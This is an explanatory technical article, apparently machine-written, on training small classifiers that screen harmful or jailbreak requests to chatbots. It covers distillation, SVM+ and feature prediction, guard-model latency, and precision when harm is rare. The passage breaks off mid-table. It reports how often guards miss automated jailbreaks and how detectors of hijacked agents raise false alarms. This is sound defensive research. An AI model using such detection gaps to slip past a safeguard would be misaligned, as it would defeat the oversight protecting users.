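# Training small harmful-request classifiers with information unavailable at deployment

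## What a small request classifier can and cannot see

A request classifier is a model that scores how harmful a user's request to an AI system is, usually before the system answers. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to catch plain misuse, such as requests for working malware, and jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around the refusals a chatbot has learned. The chatbot that the classifier guards is called the protected model. Training the protected model to refuse would be simpler, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, based on their work at Google DeepMind, that current training methods do not make refusals robust enough.

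The filter runs on every request, including harmless ones, and each run adds delay for the user and cost for the company, so it often has to be small. Its developers don't face this limit during training. They can run a much larger model on every training example, wait for the protected model's reply, or look up what the same user did a week later. Anything they learn this way that the finished classifier will not have is a training-time signal. The practical question is how much of this information a small classifier can learn to infer from the request alone.

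### One request through the system

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. The request classifier receives that text, perhaps with the earlier turns of the conversation, and returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold the company has chosen, the system refuses; otherwise, it passes the request to the protected model. Anything the classifier can use at this point is a run-time feature, and often the only one is the text of the request. In this example, the text does not show whether the user is a snoop or a house-sitter whose neighbour is abroad.

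How long a classifier takes to judge a request depends on its size and the form of its answer. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) timed several guard models, which are trained to judge whether a request or reply is harmful, on one graphics processor. The paper's own model has 0.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and reads the text in a single pass. It took 26 milliseconds for an input of 64 tokens, or word fragments, and 73 milliseconds for one of 1,024. Qwen3Guard, which has 8 billion parameters and writes its verdict out as text, took 426 and 486 milliseconds. A guard model with 27 billion parameters was faster than Qwen3Guard at both lengths because it answers with a single yes or no.

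Users may tolerate a half-second delay, but computing cost is a harder constraint. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring all traffic with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost. A company can instead run a cheap check on everything and call the expensive model only in doubtful cases. When Kramár and colleagues tested this on requests for help with cyberattacks, sending 8% of cases from a cheap check to a large model produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the error bars were wide.

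If the Wi-Fi request passes the first check, the protected model processes it, which produces activations (the internal numbers from which it computes its answer), and then writes a reply token by token. A second check can then read the request and the reply together, so it doesn't have to predict what the protected model will do. This check takes longer because the full reply must be generated first. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, ran the same 8-billion-parameter guard before and after the protected model. The guard rejected a jailbreak in 0.3 to 0.4 seconds when it ran first, but rejection took up to 8.8 seconds when it ran after one protected model and over 334 seconds after another. A commercial service would presumably generate replies much faster than a research team's single processor, but it would still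 have to generate each reply before checking it.

When the guard read requests alone, it caught only 71.6% of the jailbreaks that one automated attack produced against a 70-billion-parameter model. Cai and colleagues tried to improve on this by having a tiny model write several draft replies for the guard to read. The whole procedure took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. Compared with the request-only check, it cut the rate of missed jailbreaks by 57% on average for one attack method and by under 8% for another. These drafts substitute for the missing reply, but they have to be generated for every request. Training the classifier with the reply would aim at a similar benefit without the extra work at run time.

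### Signals that exist only in training

Developers can use six main kinds of training-time signal. Some are computed signals, which anyone could work out from the request alone with enough computation. Others are outside signals, which contain information that the request does not. If *x* is the request and *z* is the signal, *z* is a computed signal when *z = g(x)* for some procedure *g*, and an outside signal when two identical requests can have different values of *z*.

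| Training-time signal | Example for the Wi-Fi request | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Score from a larger guard model | A probability of 0.93 that the request is harmful | Computed |
| Activations of the protected model | Its internal state once it has read the request | Computed |
| Rationale (written reasoning that leads to a verdict) | "The network belongs to someone else, and nothing suggests consent" | Computed if the writer had only the request, otherwise outside |
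| Attack and category labels | "Unauthorised access", "no jailbreak tactic" | Computed if assigned from the text, outside if they record facts the text leaves open |
| Sampled reply | The refusal, or the instructions, that the model actually wrote | Outside |
| Later account behaviour | The same account asks about six more networks the next day | Outside |

A training label may or may not be recoverable from the request text. Zaratiana and colleagues had a large model, GPT-4.1, label the unsafe examples in their training data with harm categories and jailbreak strategies, which someone reading the same text could in principle reproduce. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), an attack generator draws a few jailbreak tactics from a pool and has a language model rewrite a plain harmful request with them, so the developers know which tactics went in even where the finished text leaves this unclear.

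Chatbots commonly pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same Wi-Fi request may get a refusal one time and a list of steps the next. No classifier can tell from the request alone which reply was sampled. But anyone who has the protected model can estimate the *probability* of a harmful reply by sampling many replies to the request, so that probability is a computed signal.

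In learning theory, a signal available only during training is called privileged information. The term fits best when the teacher, the richer model that supplies training targets, reads more than the student, the small model that learns from them. Training the student to match the teacher's outputs or internal states is called distillation. Much distillation is ordinary compression, in which both models read the same text. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a student of 0.5 billion parameters learned from Llama Guard 3, a guard of 8 billion whose only advantages over the student were its size and training. The student blocked 70.8% of harmful prompts, compared with the teacher's 73.6%, and wrongly blocked 3.8% of harmless ones, compared with the teacher's 4.8%.

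The teacher can read the request together with the reply, while the student learns to predict the teacher's verdict from the request alone. If the student predicts poorly, the request may not contain enough information to determine the verdict, in which case a larger student would also predict poorly.

### A harmful request with a harmless reply

Prompt harmfulness is whether a request asks for something harmful, and reply harmfulness is whether the model's answer is harmful. In the Wi-Fi example of Mishra and colleagues, one model declines and offers to help a user who has lost the password to their own network, while another begins to list the steps for breaking in. The request counts as harmful in both cases, but only the second reply does. Across seven open models, labels for the request and labels for the exchange agreed on about half of the request-reply pairs, though some of the request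 labels marked attempts to override a model's instructions rather than harmful aims.

Training a request classifier on reply labels therefore changes its task. The classifier learns which requests the protected model tends to mishandle, and a dangerous request that this model reliably refuses is labeled safe. That may suit a filter meant only to catch the protected model's failures, but it is a poor fit for a filter that must also screen requests to a later model, which may not refuse the same requests.

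Refusal is another separate label, because a harmless reply doesn't prove that the model refused. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user asking how to kill a Python process (a running program). A model that refuses to discuss violence and a model that gives the correct command have both produced a harmless reply, but only the first has refused.

### Measuring a classifier when harm is rare

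Recall is the share of harmful requests the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, 2*PR*/(*P*+*R*), which is high only if both are. Lowering the threshold for flagging can raise both recall and the false-positive rate, so each is hard to interpret without the other.

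A classifier's precision depends partly on how common harm is in the traffic. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined traffic at OpenAI, where they worked. About 3.4% of randomly drawn samples had any undesired label. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats.

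Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The 90 true alarms come with 9,999 false ones, so precision is 0.9% and F1 is under 2%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the same classifier at the same threshold would have 99% precision and 94% F1. Its false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for half of its alarms on the million requests to be correct. If each flag leads to a refusal, the classifier refuses about a hundred harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. It works much better as a first filter, because a larger model then has to read only the 1% of traffic it flags.

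Published figures show the same effect. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish safety classifier, cites a precision of 11.4% for a small version of Qwen3Guard on real user traffic, where a few percent of inputs are harmful. The study warns that broad detectors of this kind look good on test sets like the study's own, one of which is 43.7% harmful. Some of the false alarms may be due to a difference in policy, since Qwen3Guard covers categories that the Polish scheme leaves out. In the compression example above, all three classifiers had a precision above 98%, but the test set held 5,761 harmful rows and only 600 harmless ones. In a million requests of which 100 were harmful, the student's error rates would give about 71 true alarms and 38,000 false ones.

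Precision also depends on the kind of harmless request. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors meant to notice when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. When 2% of cases were attacks, one detector's precision was 11.7% against ordinary harmless cases and 3.9% against harmless cases chosen to be difficult. On a mixture of the two, it raised 12.2 false alerts for each true one. Its AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless case, still looked respectable at 0.879.

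AUROC doesn't depend on how rare harm is, so researchers who work with rare harm often prefer AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. This curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves from strict to lax. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1. A classifier that scores at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of harmful cases, which is about 0.04 on the data of Mishra and colleagues and 0.5 on a balanced set, so AUPRC values from different test sets are not comparable. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial moderation service, more directly calculates precision for assumed harm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Even the lowest of these is a hundred times the rate in the example.

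### The usual test sets, and what counts as a gain

Much of the work on request classifiers relies on a few public datasets. WildGuardTest, by Rao and colleagues, started from 1,725 pairs of request and reply. Three annotators judged the harmfulness of each request and reply, and whether the reply was a refusal. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,166 requests that real users sent to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna, of which 7.1% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks. The OpenAI Moderation set, which Markov and colleagues released, consists of web text and model-written text rather than chat requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, for comparing attacks on chatbots and the chatbots' refusals. WildJailbreak, from *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, has 262,000 synthetic pairs of request and reply.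 Its requests are either direct or written as jailbreaks, and either harmful or harmless but similar to harmful ones.

The benchmarks test different things. HarmBench contains only harmful behaviours, so a classifier that flagged everything would score perfectly on it. WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes are a demanding test for false alarms. ToxicChat is closest to a natural mix of requests, but its share of toxic requests is still about 700 times the rate of harm in the worked example. The labels also have limits. On WildGuardTest, annotators' agreement on whether requests were harmful, corrected for chance, was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement.

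None of these scores shows by itself whether a training-time signal helped. For that, one needs the transfer gain:

*transfer gain = score of the student trained with the signal − score of the label-only control*

The label-only control is an identical student trained on the same examples with only their final yes-or-no labels. Comparing a student with its teacher, as in the 70.8% against 73.6% above, measures how much was lost in compression, but it doesn't show whether the small model would have reached 70.8% from the labels alone.

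The choice of score can also hide a gain. Suppose a signal cuts the false-positive rate of the classifier in the worked example from 1% to 0.5% and leaves its recall at 90%. On a balanced test set, F1 rises by only about a quarter of a point, which a reader would probably put down to noise. Over a million real requests, the same change prevents about 5,000 false alarms.

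## Ways to train on information that will be missing later

A transfer gain requires a training procedure that uses the signal but produces a classifier that can run without it. In training, each request comes as a triple (*x*, *z*, *y*) of run-time features, training-time signal and label. A classifier that took both *x* and *z* as inputs would be missing *z* in deployment, so developers have to use *z* somewhere other than the inputs or find a stand-in for it.

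The methods for doing this come from general machine learning, and the main ones are older than today's chatbots.

| Method | What the signal does in training | What runs in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| SVM+ | Determines how much error to allow on each example | A classifier that reads *x* |
| Generalized distillation | Gives a teacher the information to produce soft labels | A student that reads *x* |
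| Feature prediction | Serves as the target for a predictor | The predictor, then a classifier that reads its output |
| Hidden-state matching | Shapes the student's internal numbers | A student that reads *x* |
| Second task | Gives the student something else to predict | The student, without its second output |

### Estimating how hard each example is

SVM+ extends the support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that draws a boundary between two classes and tries to keep every training example at least a fixed distance from it. An SVM scores a request as ⟨*w*, *x*⟩ + *b*, a weighted sum of its features plus a constant. If *y* is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, training aims for *y*(⟨*w*, *x*⟩ + *b*) ≥ 1 on every example. Real data rarely allow this, so each example *i* gets a slack ξᵢ, which is the amount by which it may fall short. A harmful request that scores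 0.4 needs a slack of 0.6. One that scores −0.5 is on the wrong side of the boundary and needs 1.5. The ordinary SVM solves this problem:

*minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ*
*subject to yᵢ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0*

The first term keeps the weights small, which makes the gap between the classes wide, and *C* is the price of slack.

Training has to estimate a slack for every example, although the finished classifier doesn't use them. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, imagine a teacher who supplies the correct slacks, which in theory would let the SVM learn from far fewer examples. Real teachers don't know the slacks, but they may have information that helps estimate them. Vapnik and Vashist (2009) had already used this idea in *A new learning paradigm*, which gave learning using privileged information its name.

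SVM+ replaces the free slacks with a function of the signal, ξᵢ = ⟨*w*\*, *zᵢ*⟩ + *b*\*. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, write the full problem in essentially this form:

*minimise ½(‖w‖² + γ‖w\*‖²) + C Σ (⟨w\*, zᵢ⟩ + b\*)*
*subject to yᵢ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ + b) ≥ 1 − (⟨w\*, zᵢ⟩ + b\*) and ⟨w\*, zᵢ⟩ + b\* ≥ 0*

Training fits both functions at once, and γ limits how strongly the slacks can vary with the signal. Developers then discard *w*\* and *b*\* and deploy only *w* and *b*. With 10,000 training requests, 300 run-time features and 20 features in the signal, the ordinary SVM estimates 10,301 numbers and SVM+ estimates 322.

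The main effect is that examples no longer get slack independently. *Machine learning with minimal use of quantum computers* (2026), which still uses SVM+, explains that the slacks of different examples now depend on how similar their signals are. Suppose *z* describes the protected model's reply. A mislabeled request can get a large slack only if its reply has something in common with the replies to other hard cases. If it does, the classifier needn't bend its boundary to fit that one label.

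Lapin and colleagues proved that an ordinary SVM can reproduce any SVM+ solution if each training example has a suitable weight. In SVM+, even a signal as rich as a full reply therefore affects the classifier only through how much each example counts. Some weighted SVMs, however, have solutions that SVM+ can't reach with any signal.

*Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, 2014) proposed a simpler two-step method called Margin Transfer. The first step trains an SVM on the signal alone and records how far each example lies on the correct side of the boundary. The second step trains an SVM on the run-time features, using that distance as the example's target margin instead of the usual 1, or using 0.1 if the distance is smaller. An example that was impossible to classify from the signal then has little influence on the second SVM.

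Margin Transfer assumes that examples that are easy to classify from the signal are also easy to classify from the run-time features. Jailbreaks are a likely exception, because a reply with working instructions makes the harm obvious, but the attacker has worded the request to hide it. Margin Transfer would then require a wide margin on the requests whose text gives the least evidence of harm.

### Copying a better-informed teacher

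Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, proposed generalized distillation, which works with any type of classifier and has three steps:

1. Train a teacher to predict the label *y* from the signal *z*.
2. Run the teacher on every training example and soften its scores with a temperature *T*. The results are the soft labels *s*.
3. Train the student to predict from *x* alone, on a weighted mix of the true labels and the soft labels.

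If *pᵢ* is the student's score for example *i*, the student minimises the average over all *n* examples of

*(1 − λ) ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ) + λ ℓ(sᵢ, pᵢ)*

Here *y* is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and ℓ is the cross-entropy *ℓ(t, p) = −t ln p − (1 − t) ln(1 − p)*, a standard measure of how badly a predicted probability *p* fits its target *t*. The imitation weight λ runs from 0 to 1.

Take a request with a true label of 1, a teacher score of 0.8 (with no softening) and a current student score of 0.6:

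- The true-label term is −ln 0.6 = 0.511.
- The soft-label term is −0.8 ln 0.6 − 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.592.
- With λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.5 × 0.511 + 0.5 × 0.592 = 0.551.

The soft-label term is larger, even though 0.6 is closer to 0.8 than to 1, because cross-entropy against a soft label never reaches zero. Its minimum here is 0.500, when the student also scores 0.8. The mixed loss equals the cross-entropy against a single blended target, (1 − λ)*y* + λ*s*, which is 0.9 in this case. Training therefore pushes the student's score from 0.6 towards 0.9, whereas the true label alone would push it towards 1.

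If the teacher had scored the same request 0.1, the blended target would be 0.55 and training would lower the student's score slightly. A confident teacher can therefore nearly cancel a label that is probably wrong, but the choice of λ matters because the teacher can also nearly cancel a correct label when its own score is wrong.

The temperature *T* controls how confident the soft labels are. With two classes, softening divides the teacher's log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), by *T* and converts the result back to a probability.

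| Teacher's score | Softened with *T* = 2 | Softened with *T* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

Lopez-Paz and colleagues use temperature to soften the teacher's scores, which exposes relations between labels that very large or very small probabilities would hide. This is most useful with many classes. A teacher that sorts requests into harm categories might give 0.99 to "hacking" and most of the remainder to "fraud", and softening raises the fraud score enough to influence the student's training. A teacher that only separates harmful from harmless gives each request a single score, and softening moves that score towards 0.5 without changing how the requests are ranked. This version of the loss softens only the teacher's scores, so a student trained at a high temperature will tend to give less extreme scores, and its threshold has to be set again.

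When *z* is the same as *x* and the teacher is the larger model, this is ordinary compression, as in the student of Llama Guard 3 described earlier. When *z* is a richer description, Lopez-Paz and colleagues expect a simple teacher and a more flexible student. In their biopsy example, a pathologist's written report makes the diagnosis easy, so the teacher can be simple, while the student has to work from the pixels of the image. A large guard model that reads the request and the reply together is both larger and better informed than a small request classifier, so if copying it helps, we can't tell which advantage was responsible.

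The teacher can be trained on *x* and *z* together instead of on the signal alone, as in *Extending Detection with Privileged Information via Generalized Distillation* (Celik and McDaniel, 2018). This is the natural choice for a request classifier because a reply is often hard to judge without the request.

Setting λ to 0 removes the teacher, which gives a label-only baseline. The teacher can also score unlabeled examples, as long as they have the signals it uses. In one of Lopez-Paz and colleagues' image experiments, distillation on 300 labeled pictures didn't improve the student, but adding soft labels for the whole training set of 50,000 did. A company with logs of requests and replies could use them in the same way.

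### Predicting the missing features

Developers can also train a predictor to estimate *z* from *x*, then give the final classifier both *x* and the estimate. Unlike the other methods, this one adds computation at deployment, because the predictor has to run on every request. The draft replies used by Cai and colleagues are similar, but they come from a tiny language model instead of a trained predictor.

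The estimate can't contain any information that *x* doesn't, so when the reply is sampled, it can at best give the probability of harm. Feature prediction can therefore help only by giving the classifier a useful intermediate quantity that would be hard to learn from the final labels.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues object that predicting the signal may be harder than the original task. Writing a pathologist's report from a biopsy image is probably harder than deciding whether the tissue is cancerous. Similarly, a predictor would have to be nearly as capable as the protected model to write out that model's reply.

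Vapnik and Izmailov's version, called knowledge transfer, partly avoids this problem because it predicts only a few quantities. It first trains a classifier on the signal and finds the few functions that its decisions mostly depend on. It then estimates each function from *x* by regression and builds the final classifier from the estimates. For replies, this might mean predicting whether the protected model refuses and whether it gives instructions, while ignoring the wording.

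Errors in the estimates can also harm the final classifier. If it was trained on true values of *z*, it may rely too heavily on the estimates. Vapnik and Izmailov recommend refitting the classifier's coefficients when the estimates are inaccurate.

### Matching hidden states and adding a second task

A student can learn to match a teacher's final score and also its hidden states, which are the activations of its layers. If *h_T* is the teacher's hidden state and *h_S* the student's, a typical loss for one example is

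*ℓ(y, p(x)) + β ‖A h_S(x) − h_T(x, z)‖²*

The second term is the squared distance between the two states, and the weight β sets how much it counts. The matrix *A* converts the student's state to the dimension of the teacher's. Developers train *A* with the student and discard it afterwards. Vapnik and Izmailov's knowledge transfer is an earlier, related method that also uses regressions to reproduce a teacher's intermediate quantities.

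A hidden state may contain thousands of numbers, while a soft label for harmfulness contains one, so the student gets much more guidance from each example. But much of that guidance may be irrelevant, because the teacher's state is likely to also reflect the text's language, topic and style, and a small student has little capacity to spare for these. The student also can't match any part of the state that depends on information missing from *x*.

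The signal can instead become a second thing for the student to predict. The student gets an additional output *q*, which shares most of its layers with the first, and training minimises

*ℓ(y, p(x)) + β ℓ(z, q(x))*

Developers remove the second output before deployment. Any remaining benefit comes from the shared layers, which had to represent the request in a way that served both predictions. The harm categories and jailbreak strategies that Zaratiana and colleagues collected could serve as second tasks. The previous method also trains a predictor on the same target, but keeps it at deployment and feeds its prediction to the classifier.

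Lopez-Paz and colleagues treat labels from other tasks as privileged information, but give them only to the teacher. They tested this on a robot arm with seven joints. For each joint, the teacher estimated the turning force from the forces at the other six, while the student had only the 21 ordinary inputs. At a suitable temperature, the student became as accurate as the teacher.

### An early application to computer security

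Celik, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) compared SVM+, distillation and feature prediction on computer security problems in *Detection under Privileged Information*. They published a short version in 2018 and described the work as the first of its kind in detection. They used small datasets and no language models, but the setting resembles request screening because a fast detector has to decide without information that a slower investigation would have.

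| Task | Run-time features | Missing at run time | Why they are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot domain names that keep changing address to hide malicious servers | Counts of address records, response delays | Registration records, server locations, similarity to known harmless names | Look-ups can take minutes or hours |
| Spot traffic from a network of hijacked computers | Packet counts and sizes | Port numbers, timing, packet contents | Attackers can change or encrypt them |
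| Sort malware into nine families | Frequencies of byte pairs | Frequencies of program instructions | Extracting them is slow and prone to error |
| Recognise a user's face | Whole photographs | Cropped and aligned faces | Cheap cameras lack the software and power |

In the traffic task, the missing features are available at run time but can't be trusted. If the deployed detector doesn't use them, an attacker gains nothing by forging them.

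The table below gives the average accuracy, in percent, on the first three tasks. A random forest is a classifier that combines many decision trees.

| Model | Domain names | Traffic | Malware families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, run-time features only | 96.5 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
| Random forest with predicted features | 98.6 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| SVM, run-time features only | 95.0 | 89.2 | 91.8 |
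| SVM with predicted features | 96.7 | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| SVM+ | 97.3 | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Distilled neural network | 97.5 | 95.7 | 92.6 |
| Best model with all features at run time | 99.4 | 98.7 | 96.6 |

SVM+ has the most consistent record. It beat the plain SVM by 2.3, 4.8 and 2.8 points. These differences are close to transfer gains as defined earlier, but they don't match exactly because, at least in the traffic task, the two methods used different functions to measure the similarity of examples. The gain on domain names is about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

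These gains came mostly from catching more bad cases. Recall rose by about four points on all three tasks, while precision rose by 2.6, 0.8 and 0.1 points. For a request classifier that screens mostly harmless traffic, reducing false alarms would often matter more. The data also had a very different mix of classes from real traffic. In the domain-name data, the more common class made up only 68% of the examples.

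Feature prediction worked well on domain names but badly on malware. The predictors couldn't estimate instruction frequencies accurately from byte pairs, and the SVM that relied on them lost 8.3 points. Its accuracy also had a standard deviation of 11.2 points between runs. Celik and colleagues trained the final classifier on the true features but gave it estimates at run time, so the mismatch described above may have contributed.

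For these three tasks, Celik and colleagues didn't report results for an identical network trained on labels alone, so the distilled network's lead over the plain SVM and random forest could come partly from the change of model.

The face task does have such a control. A small network trained on 400 whole photographs recognised 66.5% of faces, while the same kind of network recognised 89.2% on cropped and aligned faces. With the best settings, distillation raised the whole-photograph score by 11.2 points, about half of the gap between the two networks. The cropped face is a computed signal, since software can produce it from the photograph, so the student was learning to extract something already in its input.

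The abstract reports results that sound larger, with relative cuts in error of up to 7.7% for domain names, 8.6% for traffic, 7.3% for malware and 16.9% for faces. A summary table in the paper labels the same numbers as relative gains in accuracy. The table's label is right for faces, where accuracy rose from 66.5% to 77.7%, a relative gain of about 17%, and error fell by a third. The other three figures don't match the average accuracies under either label, so it is safer to rely on the accuracies.

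The methods also differ in speed. Distillation and feature prediction took about a minute to train on 1,000 examples with 50 features, while SVM+ took 30 minutes. *Simple and Efficient Learning using Privileged Information* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) later made SVM+ up to a hundred times faster to train, at similar accuracy, by penalising the square of each error. SVM+ and distillation added no computation at run time.

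Distillation needed careful tuning. Celik and McDaniel tried four temperatures and a range of imitation weights on three of the tasks, and the best setting differed for each: *T* = 1 and λ = 0.2 for faces, *T* = 2 and λ = 0.6 for domain names, and *T* = 5 and λ = 0.3 for malware. They split their data only into training and validation sets, so they seem to have chosen the best settings on the same examples they used for the reported scores, which would somewhat inflate the gains. In the worst case, the distilled model was on average 8.2% less accurate than the standard one.

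## When missing information should help, in theory

The deployed classifier has to work without the signal, which limits what any of these methods can achieve. If 30% of the people who send a certain request mean harm, the best score for its text is 0.3, whatever the developers knew about each sender in training. A signal can still reduce the number of examples a student needs to learn that score. Most of the theory is about how large this reduction can be and what it depends on.

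### The limit set by the request

Let *P(y = 1 | x)* be the probability that a request is harmful given its run-time features, and *P(y = 1 | x, z)* the probability given the signal as well. A perfect teacher outputs the second probability. Requests with the same *x* can have different values of *z*, but the student must give them all one score. The score that best fits their soft labels is the average:

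*E[ P(y = 1 | x, z) | x ] = P(y = 1 | x)*

The right-hand side doesn't involve *z*, so soft labels and yes-or-no labels lead to the same classifier if the data is unlimited and the student is flexible enough to give any request any score.

A small student is less flexible, but the result still holds for the distillation loss. Cross-entropy is a linear function of its target, so replacing each soft label with the average for its request doesn't change the total loss. If the teacher is accurate and its scores aren't softened, the best small student is the same with either kind of label. Hidden-state matching and second tasks, however, add other terms to the loss, and these can change which small student is best.

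*Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank* (Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2022) counts *z* as privileged only if the conditional mutual information *I(y; z | x)* is positive, meaning that *z* reduces uncertainty about *y* once *x* is known. It is zero for every signal computed from *x*, including a larger guard model's score.

A computed signal can still help a model with little computing power. In *Toward Privileged Foundation Models*, Ding and Akoglu (2026) trained a model to find outliers in tables of data. It learned faster and reached a lower loss when it had simple statistics calculated from the table, such as each column's mean and variance, in training and at run time. Another version had the true parameters behind the data only in training and learned to reconstruct them from the table. It did about as well as a model that received them at run time.

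*PAST* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a perfect teacher doesn't help the student. The task is to write a string of identical bits. The student writes random bits, so with ten bits it succeeds about once in 500 attempts. The teacher is given the last bit of the student's attempt in advance and repeats it at every position, so it always succeeds. But the student's earlier bits don't help predict the last one, so given only those bits, the teacher's targets are equally likely to be 0 or 1. The student already predicts these odds, so training changes nothing. The student could have solved the task by copying its own first bit, but the teacher's targets don't train it to do this.

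*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of related methods for language models, gives the rule of thumb that a signal is safe if the student can reconstruct it from its test-time inputs and harmful if the student has to memorise it.

### Fewer examples for the same precision

If 30% of the requests in a group are harmful but all of them look alike to the student, the student has to learn the score 0.3 from examples. A yes-or-no label in this group has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the average of *n* labels has a variance of 0.21/*n*.

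Suppose a teacher with the signal scores a quarter of these requests 0.9 and the rest 0.1, and that both scores are accurate. The mean is still 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, but the variance is 0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.12. Since 0.12/0.21 is 0.57, the student needs about 57% as many examples for the same precision.

| Training target | Values in the group | Variance | Examples needed to match 1,000 yes-or-no labels |
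|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label | 1 for 30%, 0 for 70% | 0.21 | 1,000 |
| Score from a partly informed teacher | 0.9 for 25%, 0.1 for 75% | 0.12 | 571 |
| Score from a teacher whose signal reveals the label | 1 for 30%, 0 for 70% | 0.21 | 1,000 |

The teacher's scores leave out some of the randomness in the labels. Of the requests scored 0.9, one in ten is harmless and would be labeled 0, while the rest would be labeled 1. This randomness has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is the difference between the labels' variance of 0.21 and the scores' variance of 0.12. If the signal reveals the label exactly, the teacher's scores equal the labels, so their variance is also 0.21 and using them no longer reduces it.

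This arithmetic assumes that the teacher's scores are already accurate, but the teacher also has to learn them from labels. With a useless signal, an accurate teacher would score every request 0.3 and the variance would be zero, so by this arithmetic the signal would be ideal. Yet learning those scores would be exactly the same problem as training the student.

A teacher can learn accurate scores from few labels by drawing on other requests. A reply with working instructions for a crime suggests harm however the request is worded, so labels on many different requests can help the teacher interpret such replies.

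Another way is to use requests that have signals but no labels. Suppose the teacher learns from *n* labeled requests in the group, then scores those and *m* unlabeled ones for the student. The variance of the student's estimate is then roughly

*0.09/n + 0.12/(n + m)*

With no unlabeled requests, the variance is 0.21/*n*, and the student gains nothing. With 1,000 labeled and 9,000 unlabeled requests, the variance is about half what it would be with the labeled requests alone. A signal that reveals the label is useless only for requests that already have labels. It does best here because it effectively labels the other 9,000.

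### Better teachers with worse students

Yang and colleagues proved a similar result for a linear model, in which the label is a number:

*y = x·w\* + u·v\* + ε*

The run-time features *x* and the hidden features *u* are independent, and ε is noise with variance σ². The signal *z* consists of some or all of the hidden features. The student can't predict anything about *u* from *x*, so its task is to estimate the weights *w\** accurately. The teacher learns from *n* labeled examples with both *x* and *z*, then scores those examples and *m* unlabeled ones. The student learns from the scores alone.

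If *x* has *dₓ* features and *z* has *d_z*, the student's expected squared error in estimating *w\** is

*dₓ(σ² + ‖v\*‖² − ‖v_z\*‖²)/(n − dₓ − d_z − 1) + dₓ‖v_z\*‖²/(n + m − dₓ − 1)*

plus a small term of order 1/(*nm*). Here ‖*v\**‖² is the variance in the labels due to all the hidden features, and ‖*v_z\**‖² is the part due to those in the signal. Ordinary regression on *x* treats all of this variance as noise and has an error of *dₓ*(σ² + ‖*v\**‖²)/(*n* − *dₓ* − 1). Distillation averages the part explained by the signal over all *n* + *m* examples.

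Suppose 50 run-time features, *x*, and 10 hidden features, *z*, all affect the label. The noise has a variance of 1, the hidden features add a variance of 3, and there are 1,000 labeled and 9,000 unlabeled examples. Ordinary regression has an error of 0.211, compared with 0.068 for distillation. Without the unlabeled examples, the two methods would produce the same weights, because regressing the labels on *x* and *z* and then regressing the predictions on *x* gives the same result as regressing the labels on *x* directly.

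The signal *z* helps here even though it is independent of the request *x*. The student could not learn to predict *z* from *x* as a second task, and a teacher that saw only *z* would not help either, because its scores would be noise to the student.

Adding a feature to the signal lowers the numerator of the formula's first term by reducing the unexplained variance, but it also lowers the denominator, because the teacher must estimate one more weight from the same labels. In the simulation by Yang and colleagues, σ was 15 and the ten hidden features had weights from 10 down to 1, and the student did best with fewer than all ten. By the formula, the tenth feature explains a variance of only 1, compared with a noise variance of 225, so including it helps only if the teacher has over 200 more labeled examples than weights.

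Yang and colleagues use this theorem to explain why the most predictive signals don't necessarily produce the best students. However, the harm in the theorem comes from the teacher having too few labels, so more labels would fix it. More labels wouldn't help a teacher whose signal reveals the labels, because it would still copy their noise.

The ranking experiments by Yang and colleagues are closer to this second problem. The team first tested distillation on three public datasets of search results, using the features most correlated with the label as the signal. Labels were scarce, since only 2.5% to 8.8% of training queries had any document marked relevant. The scores below are NDCG@8, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first eight results.

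| Training method | Yahoo | Istella | Web30k |
|---|---|---|---|
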